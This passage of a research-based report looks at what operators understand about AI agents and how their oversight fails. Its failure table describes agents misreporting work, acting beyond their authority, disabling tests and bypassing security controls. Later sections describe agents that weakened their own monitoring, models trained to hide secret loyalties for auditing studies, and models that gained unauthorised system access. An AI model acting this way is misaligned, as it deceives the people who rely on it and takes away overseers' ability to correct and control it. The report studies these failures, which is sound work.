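Longer experience does not necessarily correct such errors. The review *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes a study in which students who were used to calculators disagreed about whether the machine calculates after a number key, after a key such as "plus", or only after "equals". They could presumably all do ordinary sums, so routine use gave them little reason to notice that they were wrong.

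Better understanding did not clearly lead to more satisfying playlists. Comparing the two groups is the fairest test of the teaching, because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, and people's understanding scores didn't predict it either.

Kulesza and colleagues did find that people whose understanding improved more over the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in their answers (R² = 0.07). It accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in satisfaction with the playlists, a result that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.053). The researchers make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they write that those who improved most were "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate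 to their satisfaction".

Even a firm link would not show that understanding caused the satisfaction. People who enjoyed AuPair may have paid more attention to it and so learned more. People who did badly on the first test also had more room to improve. Kulesza and colleagues think that understanding came first. In the group with the extra lesson, people who improved more also made more adjustments, but in the other group the two were unrelated. If making adjustments had taught people how AuPair worked, improvement and adjustments should have been related in both groups. People may learn from experience with a system only if they start with a roughly correct idea of it.

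Satisfaction was also an imperfect measure of control. AuPair had songs by only about 5,300 artists, so a listener could steer it well and still not hear the music they wanted.

The extra lesson did not make AuPair feel more demanding to use, and it may have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson and for 16 of the 32 who did not. The paper reports that 22 out of 30 is significantly more than half, but a direct comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance.

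### Complete or accurate?

A teacher with 15 minutes has to leave things out or simplify them. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues studied which does more harm. They distinguished an explanation's completeness (how much of the system it covers) from its soundness (how truthful each part is).

They gave 17 people recommendations from another music system, with explanations on paper. The system chose artists based on 15 listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs with 100 decision trees, each of which tested features such as tempo and loudness. The most accurate explanations showed a sample of these trees, while the most simplified ones showed a single test on one feature as though it alone had determined the choice. The most complete explanations included a chart of the whole process, which the least complete ones left out.

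| Explanation | Participants' understanding | Their view of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | Three of the four highest scores | Most trusted |
| Complete but simplified | Second-highest average | Best value for the effort, but least trusted |
| Accurate but incomplete | Among the lowest scores | Trusted more than the simplified version, but poor value for the effort |
| Medium on both | Mostly low scores | Poor value for the effort |

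The researchers expected the medium version to be the best compromise, but most people who received it understood little. People with accurate but incomplete explanations kept returning to the detailed sheets about individual songs and didn't grasp how the system worked overall. The study suggests that completeness matters more than accuracy, but it can't establish this with only four or five people in each group.

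Every participant also assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a sheet listing everything it used. One woman read the sheet several times and still asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account.

This is a mistake about the system's internal representation, and it could matter a great deal in a machine that does more than play music. A passenger who assumes a car has information about ice may let it take a mountain road in winter. People do not seem to notice when a list of the information a system uses leaves something out. Trainers could try stating the omissions directly, such as "It has no information about ice", although the study did not test this.

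Understanding did not make people happier with the recommendations. Those who understood the system better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied.

### Checking a writing assistant

Operators also have to catch a system's mistakes. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether knowing how an AI writing assistant works helps people do this. They gave 48 people who knew little about such tools up to 20 minutes each to write a cover letter for a job.

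Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the assistant worked. For example, it explained that a language model produces the suggestions and that software filters them before the writer sees them. It also showed how the text already in the letter and any instructions the writer typed would change the suggestions.

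The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time for continuing the letter. The researchers had altered it so that two in every five suggestions contained a grammatical or spelling mistake. They chose these kinds of mistakes because people can easily recognise and fix them and seldom disagree about them. They expected people who had seen the longer video to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write better letters.

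The longer video improved understanding. For example, 79 per cent of those who had watched it knew that the software filters the suggestions, compared with 21 per cent of the others. But those who had watched it accepted more faulty suggestions, and their finished letters contained significantly more errors relative to length.

| Measure | Shorter video | Longer video |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted suggestions with a mistake, pilot study of 8 people | 22% | 11% |
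| Share of accepted suggestions with a mistake, main study of 48 people | 15% | 23% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words, main study | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Rating for ease of use, out of 5, main study | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much. This would fit the higher rating for ease of use, although that difference did not pass the stricter test the researchers used for comparing several ratings. Participants knew the assistant made mistakes, and both groups avoided many of them. Picking suggestions at random would have meant accepting faulty ones about 40 per cent of the time.

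There are several reasons to doubt that the longer video caused the extra errors. The small pilot study pointed the other way. In the main study, two-thirds of the people who saw the shorter video spoke English as their first language, compared with only 42 per cent of those who saw the longer one. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = 0.07). The analysis of accepted suggestions was also exploratory, which makes a chance finding more likely. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that this kind of teaching improves oversight, but it is not strong evidence that the teaching does harm.

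Kieras and Bovair's idea of relevance could also explain the result. Knowing how a language model continues a text doesn't help a writer notice that a verb should be plural. The longer video was more relevant to steering the assistant, and it may have had a small effect on how people did so. People who had seen it tended to write fuller instructions, such as asking for positive language that showed they were motivated and detail-oriented, while the others wrote brief ones such as "use positive language". This difference appeared in only a few cases, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many instructions they gave or how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions.

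Judges rated the two groups' letters about equally for relevance, clarity and tone. Both groups also felt equally in control. They attributed this to being able to ask for suggestions when they wanted and reject them freely. Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers who want to give writers more control may do better to improve these features than to explain how the system works.

Their paper also shows how later researchers can overstate a modest finding when they repeat it. In the 2012 AuPair experiment, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the people who had the extra lesson and the people who didn't, but the paper describes the experiment as showing that the lesson led to higher satisfaction.

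### When is the teaching worth the time?

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people use to operate software. Some people memorise a sequence of actions, such as the commands for printing a file. Others know several methods and can choose the one that suits the task. People with a mental model, in the review's narrower sense, know the system's parts and how they affect one another, so they can try out an action in their heads before taking it. The first two kinds are enough for familiar tasks, but a mental model can help with unfamiliar tasks or after an error.

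Most people use a system for routine tasks, but they may still need to know enough about how it works to recover from common faults. According to the review, even skilled users spend at least a quarter of their time making errors and recovering from them.

Someone who presses the same buttons every day can rely on memorised steps, but an operator who sets goals leaves the steps to the machine and mostly decides what to ask for, judges whether the machine's plan is sensible and corrects it when it isn't. These tasks can involve more inference than repeating a procedure, so knowing how the system works could be more useful. The AuPair experiment came closest to testing this, and it found a clear gain in understanding but no clear gain in results.

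A trainer can make a lesson more useful by asking what the operator would do differently after learning each fact. One example is the hospital robot that treats patients as asleep only if the light in their room is off. When a patient falls asleep with the light on, a nurse who knows this can switch it off or give the robot another instruction. Knowing the robot's programming language would not change what she does.

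Teaching a mechanism in detail is less worthwhile if it changes often. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers keep updating AI writing systems, so what people learn about them can quickly go out of date. They suggest giving people brief explanations while they use the system, as well as a lesson at the start.

Trainers also need to check whether their teaching has worked, and a quiz on how the system works is a poor test. In both the AuPair and the writing-assistant experiments, people who had learned more about the system did better on such questions but did not get clearly better results from it. A more useful test would give operators an unfamiliar fault or a flawed plan and record what they did. It should also include some sound plans that look odd, because people who know how a machine works can be too quick to decide it will fail.

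## What do users of today's AI agents understand, and where does delegation fail?

The most common form of goal-based control in 2026 is typing a request to an AI agent in ordinary language. The user doesn't have to set weights or write formulas, and can leave out almost any detail and let the agent fill it in.

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to tidy up her team's shared folder. The agent has to choose whether to delete, archive or just rename old files, and assume which files count as old. It also has to settle what it is permitted to do, such as whether it may move other people's files, and decide when to stop, because tidying has no natural end. A new colleague would face the same gaps in the instruction, but would probably ask before deleting anything.

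Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent the AI company sells mainly for programming. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as done, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The TNO framework for military systems reserves the "what" for people and gives the "how" to the machine, but in these sessions the agent also made about 30 per cent of the decisions about what to do.

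### Using an agent for the first time

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an AI agent for the first time. Most were frequent chatbot users. In a one-hour session, each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used Manus or OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT. Both can control a web browser. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer gave almost no help.

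Most people completed their tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they knew the agents could do them, and many were impressed. But Shome and colleagues identified five barriers:

- People didn't know what the agents could do or what their own part in the work was.
- The agents expected trust, for example with account passwords, before they had earned it.
- The agents suited people who wanted little involvement, and offered few ways to steer them partway through.
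- The agents either buried people in progress reports or made it hard to explain a complicated preference.
- The agents were bad at recognising their own mistakes and at noticing when they were stuck.

The first barrier affected how people wrote their instructions. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they sent only the first step, which the agent treated as the whole task. Others feared what the agent would do with a short first message, so they wrote a long, detailed one. Shome and colleagues call this hesitation "prompt gambling".

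The fear was reasonable. When a chatbot misunderstands a vague request, the user can usually correct it with one more message. An agent can take many steps on the same request, in real accounts and on real websites, before the user notices the misunderstanding, and the user may be unable to undo some of them.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator often froze without showing an error message. Some people didn't realise anything had gone wrong, while others blamed their own computer's security settings or their own inexperience.

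The study had no comparison group using a chatbot or doing the tasks by hand, so it can't show how much of the difficulty is specific to agents. Some of the problems may also fade with practice.

### Briefing an AI and briefing a colleague

Unlike the office manager, people with more experience spell out nearly everything. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution, all regular users of long-running AI tools, to choose a project that would take a few months. Each person then wrote one brief for an AI and one for a new colleague, spending 20 minutes on each.

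The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. For a colleague, people explained why the project mattered and left the choice of method open. For the AI, they added output templates, lists of sources to consult and rules about when to stop and check in. One researcher told the AI to wait for her approval of its search criteria before looking for papers. A designer required a daily report and then had to add that the AI should otherwise explore freely, which nobody told a colleague because they took it for granted.

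These rules reflect a mental model that Petridis and colleagues call the "literal executor", a system that follows instructions literally and misses their purpose. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would install a powerful one that was very hard to maintain. He expected a human colleague to work out that the project needed something simple.

The participants never gave their briefs to an AI, so the study measured their beliefs about AI systems but not whether those beliefs were correct. They had formed these beliefs using models from 2025 or earlier. If newer models infer more of what people want, some of the extra 171 words may be unnecessary. Even when it works, a long brief that prescribes every step gives up much of the flexibility that makes goal-based control useful.

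### Guessing what a model can do

Before wording a request, people have to decide whether to delegate the job, and they usually base that decision on a few earlier successes and failures. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how deciding this way can lead to worse results from a better model.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic. When she sees the second solve multivariable calculus, she concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas the first model is always right on the questions she gives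 it. The second model is at least as good on every question, but she gets more wrong answers from it because she trusts it with questions it can't answer.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other. A wrong answer was more likely to change people's estimates than a right one, particularly if the question was easy.

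The researchers trained a small language model to predict these judgements and used it to simulate users of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched the simulated users' expectations better than the other models did when users were willing to rely on a model they thought had a 50 per cent chance of being right. It ranked last when they required 99 per cent, as someone might for medical advice, though the differences between models were then small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1). Vafa and colleagues did not observe anyone using a model for real work, and the models they tested are now several generations old. The study is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is today.

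A capable model can also be more dangerous because people stop checking it. Suppose one model gets 200 answers in 1,000 wrong, and its user checks every answer and catches 98 per cent of the errors. Four errors get through. Another model gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, so its user stops checking, and all 10 get through. (These numbers are invented.)

Checking an answer is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to each answer, which participants couldn't see.

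The comparison revealed two gaps. The first, the calibration gap, is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own. On the multiple-choice questions, the models were somewhat overconfident, and people were even more confident in the answers than the models were. The second gap is in telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with only 59 to 60 per cent for people's confidence. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

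Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers to questions, but no better at spotting wrong ones. An agent's long, fluent report on its work could have the same effect, but the study did not test such reports.

### What newer models have changed

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, but their abilities are still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading systems match or exceed experts on many professional and scientific tests but fail at some basic tasks. Users can therefore still be wrong to assume that a system that succeeds at hard tasks will succeed at easy ones.

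Users can't rely on a model to tell them accurately how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, although models that reason before they answer give more nuanced estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, though those in the Claude family showed some improvement. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task, which is when a user who has delegated the work most needs a warning.

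A model can also estimate its average error rate correctly without being able to identify which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time. If it withheld doubtful answers to reduce its error rate to 5 per cent, it would lose more than half of its correct ones. Knowing that the model is wrong about a quarter of the time helps a user decide whether to delegate, but not which answers to check.

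### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code long asked its users by default to approve each action, which makes it possible to see how their habits change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

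Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who no longer approve each step can object only by interrupting. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it, so the figures don't show how any one person changes.

In 32 per cent of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, which often means filling a gap in the original instruction. In 17 per cent, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason was to let the user choose between approaches.

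Users who stop approving every step may not lose much protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them. The 97 per cent does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. In a controlled study, however, researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid professional testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

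Testers who saw the command late presumably knew as much about computers as those who saw it early, so the drop suggests their attention had faded. They were working in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

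Knowledge of the work seems to matter more. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user knew about the task. An accountant who had never programmed would count as an expert if she told the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce and noticed a case the script got wrong. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, against 28 to 33 per cent for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

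A background in programming made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Users therefore seem to need a working grasp of the task more than programming experience. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore have made its user look like a novice. Anthropic also didn't measure how well users understood the agent, so it's unclear from the study whether understanding the system would have helped them further.

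### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want, and left out cases where it wasn't capable of the task. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

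| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | Runs on long after it has stopped making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports work it did not do | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | Changes things outside the task, or takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Sounds too certain, or gives in to the user against the evidence | 6.8% |
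| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes a test by disabling it | 1.9% |

These are shares of complaints, and most of the communities were about programming or running AI models. To find out how common the failures were, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who often delegated work to agents. Each person read short scenarios about five of the 23 categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them.

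The ranking of failures on Reddit bore no relation to the ranking in the survey. Only 1.4 per cent of the Reddit complaints were about an agent giving in to the user against the evidence, but 15 of the 17 people asked about this failure had experienced it. Only about half of the people surveyed could describe a specific failure from memory before they saw any scenarios. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery at that stage, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it. A company that asks its staff an open question about problems with their agents will therefore miss many of those problems.

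The failures that people considered most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Five of 17 people said this had happened to them, but the true number could be higher because others may not have noticed it.

The share of complaints about adherence fell from 31 per cent to 21 per cent over the 18 months, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that people have responded by giving them larger tasks, on which an agent can waste more time and money.

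### Which failures could better knowledge have prevented?

Several of the first-time users' problems came from not knowing a simple fact about the agent. When Operator needed to sign in to Google Slides, it asked the user to take over the browser. Some participants thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves, and one complained that it was returning the work to the user. A sentence explaining that "take over" meant signing in and then returning control would have cleared up the confusion. Another participant asked for slides about bats and received little but pictures, which suited a speaker who was already an expert. A user who knew that the agent would guess instead of asking could have told it how much the speaker knew.

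Functional knowledge of this kind also helps with agents that do too much or never finish. One person in the survey now tells the agent not to write code until the two have agreed on the scope, and limits its time and number of attempts. An agent can still get stuck, but the limits cap the time and attempts it wastes, and a user can set them without knowing why agents get stuck.

Users can't prevent false reports, but they can avoid relying on them. In one case from Reddit, an agent reported updating 15 files when it had updated only 14. A user who knows that agents make such claims can check the files. Another survey participant made a habit of reviewing every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. This takes time, and it works only for people who can recognise a correct change.

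Knowing more about agents helps much less when the user has already given the right instruction. Agents that ignored an explicit instruction accounted for 13.0 per cent of the reported failures, and agents that departed from the expected or agreed course accounted for another 11.5 per cent. Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy in the survey, at 36 per cent of those proposed, but an agent that ignored the first instruction may ignore the next. Taking away its permission to delete files is more reliable than telling it not to, provided the software enforces the restriction.

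Users have no way to notice some other failures. Operator's screen could look the same whether it was working or frozen, much as the Therac-25's display didn't show its operators whether the machine had registered their edits. A user also can't see her data leak into a stranger's session. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). To detect that kind of failure, people need a record that the agent can't alter.

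## What can an operator know about a system that its builders do not fully understand?

When an office manager asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder, neither the manager nor the company that built the agent can look up how it will decide which files are old. Perseverance's engineers can explain why its scheduler leaves out an activity, because they wrote the rule that it never moves an activity it has already placed. A language model's engineers write the program that trains it, but nobody writes the procedure the trained model uses to choose its next word or action.

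### Billions of numbers without labels

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. It turns text into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each token that could come next. The weights start random. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Further training rewards the answers and actions that people or other models rate highly.

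A language model's weights have no labels, unlike the weights in a goal function, where a passenger can see 0.2 beside "safety" and know what the number is for. One version of Llama 3.3, a model that researchers often study, has about 70 billion weights, and reading them all would not tell an operator whether the model would delete a colleague's files.

Systems written by hand can also become too complicated to follow. The expert systems of the 1980s applied collections of written rules. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that each rule could be reasonable by itself while the whole collection was inconsistent or incomplete. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an older review, finds logical rules generally easier to inspect than neural networks, but asks whether this still holds for 100,000 rules.

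### The dependability argument

Engineers who certify aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems expect to understand the critical parts almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. The builders identify what could cause harm, remove the causes or limit their effects, and then show what each critical part does and why it is safe. They present the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. A neural network doesn't fit this process because its behaviour comes from training and its builders can't give the reasons for it.

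Testing alone can't replace that understanding when failures have to be extremely rare. Regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Suppose engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing. A standard calculation, which treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, gives the chance that it will run for another m hours without failing:

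n / (n + m)

If a system has run for n hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another n without one is only a half. To have even that much confidence about the next billion hours, engineers would have to test the system for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

Engineers who understand a system can learn more from each hour of testing. If they already have strong reasons to believe that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. They can also start with a small fleet. If the fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and the first year's record is then evidence that the fleet can run for a second. The builders of a neural network lack such reasons, so they may not be able to claim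 the tenfold gain.

The formula also applies roughly to the office manager. If her agent has completed 100 tasks without a serious mistake and she knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will complete the next ten without one is about 91 per cent, and the chance for the next 100 is about 50 per cent. Both figures assume that the new tasks resemble the old ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour as it runs and intervene if necessary. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance software can check its position and turn it back, so nobody has to understand the AI that flies it.

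Guards are harder to build when they have to recognise things. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must detect them, which usually also requires machine learning. If the guard relies on the car's own model of the road, it will repeat the car's mistakes. Conventional emergency braking avoids this problem, but it is crude and doesn't cover every kind of collision.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits and a third can shut it down. A self-driving car could include a second learned system, built differently from the first, as one of its layers. But if each learned system fails once in 10,000 uses, engineers can't assume that both will fail together only once in 100 million, because some situations are hard for both.

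A guard for a general-purpose language model also lacks information about how the output will be used. When someone asks the model to rewrite an essay, the guard can't distinguish improving their English from hiding plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to let the people who build particular applications add their own guards. They accept that many uses of AI need less assurance than an aircraft does, but find it hard to say which requirements can be relaxed, or by how much.

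Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, state this idea more broadly. Their "understandability principle" is that the more people understand what is going on inside an AI, the more likely they are to align it. They caution that the principle applies so widely that it may be close to an "applause light", a statement that wins approval without guiding any decision.

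The principle is more useful to designers when it leads to a specific choice, such as storing a system's preferences explicitly. The TNO framework does this by keeping the goal function separate so that outsiders can inspect it. The principle is less useful to an operator with an hour to learn about the system, because it doesn't tell her which facts to learn first. She can choose better with Kieras and Bovair's test, which is whether a fact helps her work out what to do.

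### What the operator of an agent can still know

An agent's next action depends in large part on ordinary software outside the model's weights, which engineers wrote and can explain. Operators can learn how this software handles information, much as they can learn what data a route planner uses.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the operator's request, the files the agent has opened and a record of its work so far. Suppose the limit is 100,000 tokens, and the office manager starts by telling the agent not to move the finance team's files. If the agent then reads 120,000 tokens of documents, the software has to drop or summarise some text, and her instruction may disappear. She can reduce the risk by splitting the job up, or by putting the rule in standing instructions if the software adds those to every request.

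Conversations don't normally change a model's weights. An agent that seems to remember last week's work is usually using notes that its software saved and copied into the context window. Unless a correction is saved, the agent will probably repeat the mistake. A saved note can also go out of date, for example when the folder owner it names leaves the company. Some products let operators read and edit these notes, which is about as close as they can get to inspecting what the agent treats as true.

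An agent acts through tools, such as a browser or an email account, and the permissions on those tools limit what it can do. When software enforces these permissions, the operator can rely on them without understanding the model. But she has to consider everything a tool makes possible. An agent without a "delete" button can still delete files if it has permission to run commands on the computer.

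One successful trial run is weak evidence of how an agent will behave later, because the software usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same request can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain job 5 per cent of the time. The chance that ten trial runs all succeed is about 60 per cent, but the chance of at least one failure in the next 20 runs is about 64 per cent.

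The training cut-off is the date after which the model's training data contain little or nothing. An agent that prepares invoices may apply an old tax rate if the rate changed after that date. The operator can supply the current rate or have the agent look it up. Knowing the cut-off helps her identify which facts may be out of date, even if the agent gives no sign of doubt.

Small changes in wording can change the result, and researchers often can't explain why. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a model's calculations separately for each prompt. When the same task appeared in several languages, the model used some of the same components but passed different signals between them. A team that has tested an agent only in English should test it again before using it in Spanish. An operator can also try several wordings of an important request on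 a copy of her files to see whether the outcome changes.

### What researchers can see inside a model

These facts help an operator predict what an agent can't know or do, but not which of the remaining actions it will choose. Interpretability researchers try to explain such choices from the model's internal calculations. They often study activations, the numbers a model produces while it processes a particular text.

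*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed individual prompts. The researchers built a more readable copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how the features influenced one another. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check this path, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those maps captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

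A newer method produces explanations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

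An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the writer as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

In a harder test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent without them, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The descriptions can also be wrong, and some mention details that were never in the text, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

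Looking inside a model is not always the best way to find a hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
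|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that wrote many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of long test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all relied on varied prompts and needed no access to the model's internal calculations. Tools that used such access helped with some models, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in one group, but made little difference in others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tested medical models with planted biases, all three internal tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find. Researchers had planted the behaviour in both studies, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools which do well in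 such tests may help less with behaviour that arises naturally.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" in one language model have one main job. A neuron is a small unit of the network, and its poles are its positive and negative outputs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons are predictable and that people can describe them concisely. But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Even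 if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing what an agent will do with a vague request.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour and finding its causes.

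Operators can use little of this research directly. Anyone can explore the descriptions for several open models online, but a Claude subscriber can't inspect the activations behind the answers she gets. She benefits mainly when the developer fixes a fault or describes it in the model's documentation.

### What system cards can tell an operator

A system card is a document in which a developer publishes a model's test results and known weaknesses. It is the nearest equivalent of the list of limits that a robot's developer gives a buyer.

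System cards can identify weaknesses in advance. In summer 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another case of unauthorised actions. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to two tendencies that earlier system cards had described: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

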